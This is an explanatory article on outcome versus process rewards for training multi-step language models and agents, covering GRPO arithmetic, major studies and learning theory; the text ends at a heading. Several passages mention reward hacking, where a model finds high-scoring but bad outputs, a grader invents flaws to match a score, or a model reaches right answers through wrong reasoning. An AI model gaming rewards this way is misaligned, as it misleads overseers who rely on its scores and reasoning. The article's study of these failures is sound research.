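# Outcome and process supervision for multi-step AI judgments, and the tie between exploration and reasoning in interactive tasks

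## What does it mean to reward an AI's verdict or its steps?

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways to train an AI system that works through a problem in several steps before answering. Outcome supervision bases the reward only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision rewards or penalizes individual steps. Researchers developed both largely by training large language models, the text-generating systems behind modern chatbots, on mathematics problems. They now also apply them to agents, which are models that use tools to do things like search the web, run code and look up records.

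In a multi-step judgment, a model either grades another system's work or investigates a question itself, for example to reach a diagnosis or answer a research question. In both cases, the *verdict* is the model's final judgment ("correct", "task failed", or an answer). A *step* is one unit of the work before the verdict, either a piece of written reasoning or an action such as a search.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of grading. The problem is to compute 0 raised to an enormous positive power, and the candidate solution has three short paragraphs. The first correctly states that the exponent is a huge positive integer. The second applies the rule that a positive number to the power 0 equals 1, which confuses the base with the exponent, and the third gives the answer as 1. A small language model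 grades the solution paragraph by paragraph, accepts the first, rejects the other two, and concludes that the answer is wrong. Grading therefore involves two sets of steps, the paragraphs of the solution and the grader's written checks on them, and it helps to ask which set a given reward applies to.

### A refund, in two versions

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to settle complaints. A customer writes that a refund of 60 euros never arrived, and the agent must decide whether the shop paid it. The agent also has three records. In the support chat, an employee wrote that the refund had gone out. The order page shows the status "refunded". The payment ledger has two lines: a refund of 60 euros on 3 March, and a reversal of the same amount on 5 March, after the customer's bank rejected the transfer. The right verdict is "not paid".

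In the static version of the task, the agent has the message and all three records from the start. It can still go wrong if, for example, it reads the ledger line of 3 March, overlooks the line of 5 March, and answers "paid". Since it had all the information it needed, the fault lies in how it read the ledger.

In the interactive version, the agent starts with only the customer's message and must choose which records to open and when to stop. Suppose it opens the support chat, then the order page, finds that they agree, and answers "paid" without opening the ledger. Its inference from those two records was reasonable, but the ledger contradicted them. The wrong verdict is the same as before, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to open the right record or misread the records it had. This becomes a serious problem when training rewards only the verdict.

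You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the same contrast into symbols for the case of grading. A judge with a fixed packet of evidence computes

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is whatever context came with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. A judge that gathers evidence runs a loop instead. At each turn $t$ it has a state $h_t$, which summarises what it has seen so far. It picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$, receives an observation $o_t$ in return, and folds that observation into the next state:

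$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \operatorname{update}(h_t, a_t, o_t).$$

When checking ends, the judge forms its verdict from the state it has reached. In the refund case, $a_t$ might be "open the order page" and $o_t$ the text of that page. You et al. point out that work that looks complete on its own can still conflict with files or database records outside it, just as the order page can conflict with the ledger.

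A *trajectory* is the full record of such a run, with the agent's steps, the observations they returned and the verdict. A *rollout* is a single sampled attempt at a task during training. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can produce many different rollouts for the same complaint, and it may open the ledger in only some of them.

### Two kinds of reward

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the two rewards in a form that fits both versions of the refund task. For a task $x$ and a verdict $y$, the outcome reward is one score at the end:

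$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a checker finds } y \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The process reward adds up a score for every step. If the work has $T$ steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ in the light of the steps up to that point,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

Suppose the agent that misread the ledger wrote three reasoning steps: the ledger has an entry for this order, the entry records 60 euros going out on 3 March, and no later entry changes that. The outcome reward is 0. If a sound step earns 1 point and an unsound one earns 0, the process reward is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the step scores show that the error is in the last step.

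What counts as a sound step depends on the scoring convention. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct" and every step from there on got "incorrect", so a label describes the whole solution so far. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps individually as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. They gave no supervision past the first incorrect step. Both schemes were built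 for written mathematics. An action such as opening the order page is neither true nor false, so somebody has to decide what a useful action is in order to score it.

"Process" also has a wider use. Uesato and colleagues classified training a model to imitate complete human-written solutions as a process-based method because each line of the solution is a target, even though no step receives a score. What follows concerns the narrower sense, in which steps receive rewards or penalties.

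### Reward models and the labels behind them

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can score the verdict by comparing it with the answer key. Where no such program exists, developers train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a piece of work and returns a score. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores a whole solution or trajectory, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists the correctness of the final answer, human preference and task-specific quality among the things an ORM's score can represent.

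The training of the two is closely alike. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives both a cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is

$$-\big[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log(1-p) \,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted probability of "correct" and $y$ is the label, 1 or 0. The loss is close to zero when $p$ is near the label and grows as the two move apart. For a PRM, $y$ is the correctness of one step, and the model predicts it at the end of that step. For an ORM, $y$ is the correctness of the final result, and the usual practice is to copy this one label onto every token of the solution. (A token is the unit in which language models read and write, typically a word or part of a word.) An ORM trained this way also returns numbers midway through a solution, but they estimate the chance that the solution will end in a right answer, whereas a PRM's numbers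 estimate whether each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used only the number at the final token as the ORM's score.

It is easy to assume that an ORM learns from verdicts and a PRM from human comments on steps. The type of model and the source of its labels are in fact separate choices. Fan and colleagues compare published PRMs according to the supervision behind them, and four basic sources appear, sometimes in combination:

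| Source of the labels | How a PRM gets them |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | People read solutions and label the steps |
| Continuations from a step | A model completes the solution many times from that step, and the label reflects whether the completions reach the right answer |
| A stronger model | The stronger model labels the steps, and the PRM learns to reproduce its labels |
| Results of whole trajectories | Nobody labels steps; the PRM's step scores emerge from training on final results alone |

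The continuation method draws all its information from final answers, but it still produces a PRM. Lambert classifies a model as a PRM if its loss uses a label for each reasoning step, wherever the labels came from. Lightman and colleagues did the reverse, using a large PRM to label whole solutions as right or wrong and then training smaller ORMs on those labels. Much of the interest in cheaper sources of labels comes from the cost of human step labels.

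The terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision" also have two meanings in this literature. Lightman and colleagues use them for the supervision that the reward model receives, and they never use reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. Other authors use them for the reward that the solution-writing model itself receives. A comparison of outcome and process supervision that holds in one sense may not hold in the other.

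### From a reward to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the training algorithm compares the reward for that attempt, or rollout, with a baseline. The baseline is needed because a reward of 1 means little on a complaint that the agent nearly always settles correctly, but a good deal on one that it usually gets wrong. The rollout's *advantage* is how much better or worse it scored than the baseline. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

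Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same question. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts, gives each one a reward $r_i$, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

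Every token in rollout $i$ then receives the advantage $A_i$. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and multiplies this by the advantage, and training pushes the result upwards. A clip on the ratio removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups had 64 members. Four are enough to follow the arithmetic. Here are four rollouts of the interactive refund task, where the right verdict is "not paid":

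| Rollout | What the agent did | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the ledger and read both lines | Not paid | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opened the ledger and overlooked the reversal | Paid | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Opened only the chat and the order page | Paid | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Opened only the chat, then guessed | Not paid | 1 | +1 |

The mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If the agent wrote 400 tokens in rollout 2, all 400 receive −1, including those that requested the ledger. The same request in rollout 1 receives +1, as does the guess in rollout 4. The text of the records receives no advantage because, according to *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), only the tokens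 that the model wrote count towards the update when training search agents.

The exact figures depend on the implementation. Lambert's sample code uses a standard deviation that divides by $G - 1$ instead of $G$, which gives advantages of about ±0.87 for this group. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are ±0.5. Its designers objected that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, for instance, the formula above gives the one success an advantage of about +1.73. Lambert notes, however, that a rare success on a hard question may be worth amplifying. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group offers nothing to learn from.

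*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps helped or hurt a result. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step in a rollout the same credit and relies on averaging over many rollouts to correct the errors. How much averaging that takes depends partly on length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts a single written solution at roughly 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that interact with an environment commonly take between 10 and 100 turns and use 100,000 tokens or more. If such a rollout fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

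GRPO also has a process version. A PRM scores every step of every rollout, the algorithm normalises the scores using their overall mean and standard deviation, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Take two rollouts of the static refund task, each with two steps, finding the ledger lines and drawing the conclusion. In one rollout both steps are sound and score 1 and 1. In the other the agent finds the lines but misreads them, so the steps score 1 and 0. After normalisation a 1 becomes about +0.58 and a 0 about −1.73. The tokens of the sound rollout receive +1.15 in the finding step and +0.58 in the concluding step. In the faulty rollout the concluding step receives −1.73 and the finding step receives 0.58 − 1.73 = −1.15. The finding step was sound, but it is still penalised, though less than the concluding step, because its advantage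 includes the score of the later mistake.

### Training a model and choosing among its answers

Developers can use step scores to train a model or to select among its outputs without changing it. In best-of-N sampling, they sample many answers to the same question, score them all with a reward model and keep the best. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, they must first combine its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps are correct, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 come to 0.81, while steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 come to 0.29. A simple average would give the second solution 0.76 despite its doubtful step. Another option is to take the lowest step score. A PRM can also be used during the search itself, to cut off unpromising lines of reasoning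 before they reach an answer.

Uesato and colleagues used their reward models both to select outputs and to train the language model, and one of their methods combined the two. At each step of a problem, the language model proposed 96 candidate steps and the process reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one, until the solution reached an answer. The researchers then trained the language model on the resulting solutions.

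## Does rewarding the steps give better results than rewarding the verdict?

The answer depends on how a study measures results. Some studies count correct final answers, others have people check whether the steps are sound, and others test how well a reward model picks a correct solution from many samples. Two comparisons from before 2025 are still central to the debate, although the models they used are now old.

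### Grade-school problems: equal answers, unequal steps

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. Trace error excludes solutions with wrong answers because a program can already filter them out.

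The most outcome-based method started with a model that had five worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that ended in the right number, and repeated the cycle. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions, which is process supervision only in the wider sense. Other versions added an ORM or a PRM to choose among 96 solutions at test time, and some of these also used it to supply the training signal.

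| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement with an ORM, no human solutions beyond the prompt | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
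| Imitation, then reinforcement with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have very different trace errors but nearly the same final-answer error. The outcome-based method reached that final-answer error with only one to four label tokens per question, while imitation needed hundreds.

A filter on final answers keeps every solution that ends in the right number, however it got there, so a model trained this way can give right answers with wrong reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model multiplied correctly and answered 12, but also wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day. Training on final answers makes sentences like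 these more likely along with the sound arithmetic, just as it rewarded the agent that guessed "not paid" in the refund example.

The last two rows are the study's closest test of process supervision in the narrow sense, and they show the ORM and the PRM performing about equally well. One reason is that the ORM had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warned that this finding may not carry over to other domains, since wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. The two reward models were also related from the start, because the PRM began with the ORM's parameters and then learned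 from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

The trace error rates are noisy because they rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row becomes 7.9% if both raters must see an error and 31.7% if one is enough, while the 11.4% in the second row ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. Still, sounder steps seemed to help in practice. When the researchers let the system decline the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the imitation-trained model and threefold for the outcome-trained one. They tentatively suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when the steps are a reliable guide to the answer.

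### Harder problems: choosing among many solutions

A year later, Lightman and colleagues instead tested which reward model was best at picking a right solution from a large pool, using problems from MATH, a much harder dataset. A PRM built on GPT-4 and trained on about 800,000 human step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, with 1,860 candidates per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, extra candidates made the ORM slightly worse, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it mistakenly scores highly.

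The ranking was the same on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training. With 100 candidates per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM beat majority voting only on the competition mathematics questions and did worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

This large comparison has two confounds. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, drawn at random, while the researchers picked convincing wrong solutions for the PRM's labellers. The ORM's labels also came from checking final answers, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labelled correct.

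To remove these differences, the researchers ran a second experiment on models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute, and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three kinds of small reward model on identical sets of solutions:

- The first learned from the large PRM's step labels.
- The second learned from one label per solution, "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step.
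- The third learned from one label per solution, based on the final answer.

With 500 candidates per problem, the step labels gave the best selection at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per training problem. The whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second and the final-answer labels last.

The size of the advantage therefore depends on the outcome baseline. The gap over final-answer labels includes the damage from lucky solutions. Comparing against the large PRM's whole-solution labels comes closer to isolating the value of knowing where the first error lies, but those labels already depend on a check of every step. Lightman and colleagues preferred this second baseline because they thought MATH had unusually many lucky solutions, but they said it was unclear which was more appropriate and left readers to decide. For many judgments, the first baseline seems more realistic.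 If "paid" and "not paid" are equally common, a coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, so lucky successes should be more frequent than in a problem whose answer is an arbitrary number.

Lightman and colleagues attributed the apparent conflict with the 2022 result to the amount of data. In their experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of step labels grew. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also tested different things, since only Uesato and colleagues trained the model that writes the solutions.

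### Why DeepSeek went back to final answers

The most influential training recipe of 2025 used no reward model for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. Fixed rules rewarded the right format and correct answers, which were checked by comparing the final answer with the key or running a program against test cases. On AIME 2024, a demanding high-school math competition, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

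The team had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which charts how research projects changed course. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a fine-grained step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned PRM is also prone to *reward hacking*, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good. Countering this requires retraining the PRM as the model changes.

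Only the first two objections are specific to rewarding steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also raises reward hacking as an objection to outcome-based reward models, so the team was choosing rules over learned models as much as verdicts over steps. For general requests, where no rule was available, the team did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more training on them risked reward hacking. R1's results show how far final-answer rewards can improve a model on problems with checkable answers, but the benchmarks mostly score answers and programs, so they don't show whether the reasoning is sound.

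PRMs also worked poorly as guides for search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that PRM-guided searches used more computation than best-of-N sampling and did no better, and that the PRM's scores became less reliable further into a solution. Uesato and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2022, when selecting after every step at test time raised final-answer error by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with ranking whole solutions.

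### Proofs, where a right answer is not enough

A mathematical proof often has no final number to check, so R1's training method doesn't apply. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, reported that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted flawed ones as valid. The researchers therefore trained a grader first, then used it to reward a proof writer.

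The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal error. At first its reward depended on the format of its response and on how close its score $s'$ came to an expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This is outcome supervision of a grader, and it has the same weakness as outcome supervision of a problem solver. If a proof deserves a score of 0.5, the grader earns full reward for answering 0.5 even if it invented the flaw it describes.

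The team therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' ratings of the grader's analyses. It checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a right score with a rating of 0 now earns nothing. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. As with the grade-school problems, the verdicts were equally good and the grounds for them improved. The meta-verifier itself produced those ratings, though, so the grader may partly have learned to satisfy that particular model.

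The proof writer must also grade its own work. Its reward, for a response in the right format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the accuracy of the writer's own score multiplied by the rating of its self-analysis. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer identifies its flaws accurately and 0 if the writer declares it perfect. A perfect proof, accurately assessed, earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and repairing flaws before it submits.

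The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. These scores measure the whole system, including a test-time search that began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, so they don't isolate the effect of rewarding sound grounds.

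Shao and colleagues retrained the grader as the proof writer improved, a burden that R1's developers had avoided. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labels with repeated machine grading, using the meta-verifier to confirm the reported flaws. Work on grading written proofs continued with, for example, *ProofVerifier* (2026).

### How much weight should the steps get?

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly varied the balance between the two rewards. They trained a small model with 107 million parameters on generated stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects or are related to one another. The stories come with four kinds of question. Deductive questions ask for the state of an object after a series of events, such as who ends up with it. Abductive questions ask for a missing event or fact. The third kind requires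 inferring a rule about family relations, and the fourth requires applying a relation by analogy. A program supplies the correct answer and chain of reasoning for every question.

Let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and $P$ be 1 if the entire written chain matches the right one. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) A & \text{if } A = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } A = 0, \end{cases}$$

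and the researchers tried $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with two different mixtures of training problems. With $\lambda = 0$, a pure outcome reward, the model became *worse* at abductive questions than it had been before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 on the chain was enough to recover the loss. Deductive questions improved most at 0.8, and the other two kinds showed no steady trend above 0.2.

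The effect of $\lambda$ is easiest to see in a group of four rollouts. Say one has a right answer and a right chain, one has a right answer and a faulty chain, and two have wrong answers. The GRPO formula then gives these advantages:

| Rollout | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right chain | +1 | +1.21 | +1.70 |
| Right answer, faulty chain | +1 | +0.77 | −0.24 |
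| Wrong answer (two rollouts) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.73 |

At 0.8, training makes the lucky rollout less likely. The formula also suggests why even a small weight might help. If all four answers are right but only two of the chains are, a pure outcome reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With any positive $\lambda$, the two rollouts with right chains get a higher reward, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 for those two and −1 for the others.

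The experiment is weaker evidence about final answers, because Zhu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both the answer and the chain matched. A model that gave more right answers with worse chains could therefore score lower. Even $\lambda = 1$ is not a pure process reward, since a wrong answer always gets a reward of zero. Each setting also had only one training run.

### An agent that analyses data

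Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, extended the comparison to agents that write and run code to answer questions about data files. They first tested existing PRMs and found that these models repeatedly missed "silent errors", where the code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result. The models also repeatedly gave low scores to harmless trial and error, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error message.

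Their own model, DataPRM, can run code to check a step before scoring it. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an irrecoverable error and 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct from the feedback. The researchers compared it with other PRMs and with majority voting on two benchmarks, DABStep and ScienceAgentBench, by choosing among 16 attempts per task:

| Method of choice | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
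|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| PRM for mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 29.1% | 20.5% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 40.9% | 25.6% |

The large mathematics PRM did clearly worse than a simple vote, while DataPRM did modestly better. On ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM's lead over the vote comes to two of the 78 tasks used.

Qiu and colleagues then used DataPRM to train an agent with GRPO. Half of the reward was the outcome and half was the average step score, with the last step's score corrected to agree with the outcome. For example, if an agent's first three steps each score 1 but its fourth ends in a wrong answer, its step average is 0.75 and its total reward is 0.375. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, it would receive no reward. The agent trained this way answered 78.7% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other data analysis benchmarks, and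 outperformed an agent trained on outcomes alone.

The two agents also differed in the variety of their outputs, which the researchers measured as *entropy*. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Under the outcome-only reward, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. Under the mixed reward, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3, the share of questions with at least one right answer in three attempts, rose only with the mixed reward.

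Qiu and colleagues credit the finer-grained reward. Part of the reason may be that only the step scores can rank rollouts when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. Each group had four rollouts, so if an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a question, all four succeed in about 41% of groups ($0.8^4$).

However, the mixed reward averages the step scores into one number per rollout, so it does not identify which step was bad. *DeepSeekMath-V2* and the story experiments also use one reward number per response. These results therefore support including step quality in the reward, but provide little evidence about the benefit of assigning credit step by step.

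*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level credit on mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, where a final-answer reward would usually be zero for every rollout. A judge with access to a reference solution scored the work from 0 to 1 after each segment, and each segment after the first received the change in score as its advantage. If the scores after three segments are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the second segment gets +0.25 and the third gets −0.25. A second version gave the whole attempt one graded score. The method prepared the model for later training on final answers better than GRPO with a final-answer reward did. Both versions reward partial progress, so this result supports partial credit in general, not step-level credit in particular.

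### The results by what each study measured

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Uesato and colleagues: final-answer training against imitation | Nearly equal |
| Final answers | Uesato and colleagues: reinforcement with an ORM against a PRM | Nearly equal |
| Final answers | Qiu and colleagues: mixed reward against outcome only | Mixed reward better |
| Soundness of steps | Uesato and colleagues: final-answer training against imitation | Imitation better; an ORM closes much of the gap |
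| Soundness of a grader's analysis | Shao and colleagues: with and without the meta-verifier's reward | Better with it; score accuracy unchanged |
| Answer and steps together | Zhu and colleagues: different weights on the steps | Some weight on steps prevents a loss on abductive questions |
| Choice among samples | Lightman and colleagues: PRM against ORM | PRM better |
| Choice among samples | Qiu and colleagues: PRMs against majority vote | DataPRM better; a large mathematics PRM worse |

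The case for rewarding steps is strongest when the steps themselves matter. For final answers, the older mathematics results show little difference between rewarding steps and rewarding the verdict, and the clearest gain from rewarding steps comes from a single study of data analysis agents. Using a PRM to choose among samples can help a great deal or do harm, depending on whether the PRM suits the task. None of these studies had people check whether training on process rewards made an agent's searches and other actions sounder.

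## How much harder is it to learn from verdicts alone?

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices with two options each, and an attempt succeeds only if all 20 are right. A random attempt has a 1 in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) chance of success, or about one in a million. A learner told only whether it succeeded rules out just one sequence with each failure, and it needs about 727,000 random attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If someone instead marks each choice as right or wrong, the learner can switch the wrong ones and have the full sequence after at most 20 corrections.

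The difficulty comes largely from the all-or-nothing scoring, so this example is not a decisive case for feedback on steps. Suppose the learner still gets one number per attempt, but that number is the count of right choices. The learner can then find the sequence in about 20 attempts by switching one choice at a time and watching the count. It can also learn from random attempts that someone else recorded. For each choice, it compares the average count of the attempts that took one option with the average of those that took the other. The right option adds one point on average, and with 400 attempts the standard error of the comparison is about 0.22, so the difference is easy to detect.

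Theorists have therefore tried to establish when learning from outcomes is only slower and when it is infeasible. They model a task as a *Markov decision process* with $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the *horizon*. At each step the learner takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. With step feedback the learner sees the reward of every step, and with outcome feedback it sees one number per trajectory, which on average equals the total reward. Theorists measure difficulty by the number of trajectories a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

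### Coverage

In *offline* learning, the learner works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. How well it can do depends on whether the recordings contain the actions that a good policy would take, and coverage measures this. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the recordings and $\pi$ the policy of interest. Write $p_\pi(h,s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. There are two coverage numbers, one for steps and one for trajectories:

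$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{p_\pi(h,s,a)}{p_\mu(h,s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}.$$

A low number means good coverage. If the recorded agent opened the payment ledger in one refund case out of ten and a good agent always opens it, the ratio for that action is 10. If the recorded agent never opened it, the ratio is infinite.

In the 20-choice task, suppose the state is only the position in the sequence. Random attempts pick the correct option half the time at every position, so $C_{\text{step}}$ for the perfect policy is 2. They produce the full correct sequence once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$. If learning from outcomes required good coverage of whole trajectories, it would usually be impractical for long tasks.

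### Turning totals into step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that coverage of steps is enough when the outcome is a sum. Their procedure splits the recorded trajectories into two halves. On the first half, it searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2.$$

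It then labels the steps in the second half with these estimated rewards and passes the result to any offline method that requires step rewards.

The theorem has the following assumptions:

- The trajectories come independently from one policy in a Markov decision process.
- Each label $R$ is the exact sum of the true step rewards, and this total lies between 0 and 1.
- The true reward function is one of the candidates in $\mathcal{R}$.

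Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated value of every policy $\pi$ differs from its true value by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories. To push this below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $H^3 C_{\text{step}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Doubling the number of steps multiplies that by eight if coverage stays the same. In the all-or-nothing task, going from 20 choices to 40 multiplies the difficulty by a million.

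In this simple version, the recordings must cover every policy the offline method might output. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic method, which assumes the worst about poorly covered actions, needs the recordings to cover only the best policy.

Totals can be used to estimate step rewards because the Markov property limits how often an overrated step and an underrated one can cancel. Suppose the recordings contain two routes into a state and two ways of continuing from it. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors in the estimated rewards along the routes, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the errors along the continuations. A policy that depends only on the current state can't match its continuation to the route it took, so all four combinations appear in the recordings. A good fit makes $e_1+f_1$, $e_1+f_2$, $e_2+f_1$ and $e_2+f_2$ all close to zero, which forces $e_1 \approx e_2$ and $f_1 \approx f_2$.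 The fit may still overrate both routes by 0.1 and underrate both continuations by 0.1, but this is harmless because the errors cancel in every combination. The argument can fail at states that the recordings rarely visit, but a new policy visits those states at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as the recorded policy did.

All this requires different trajectories to pass through the same states, which is a serious restriction for language models. When a model writes token by token, its state is the whole text so far, so two texts never share a state after they first differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces to trajectory coverage. The same holds for an agent whose state is the full record of its search. In the 20-choice task, a learner whose state included all its earlier choices would have a $C_{\text{step}}$ of $2^{20}$ instead of 2.

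### Which step scores are safe to reward?

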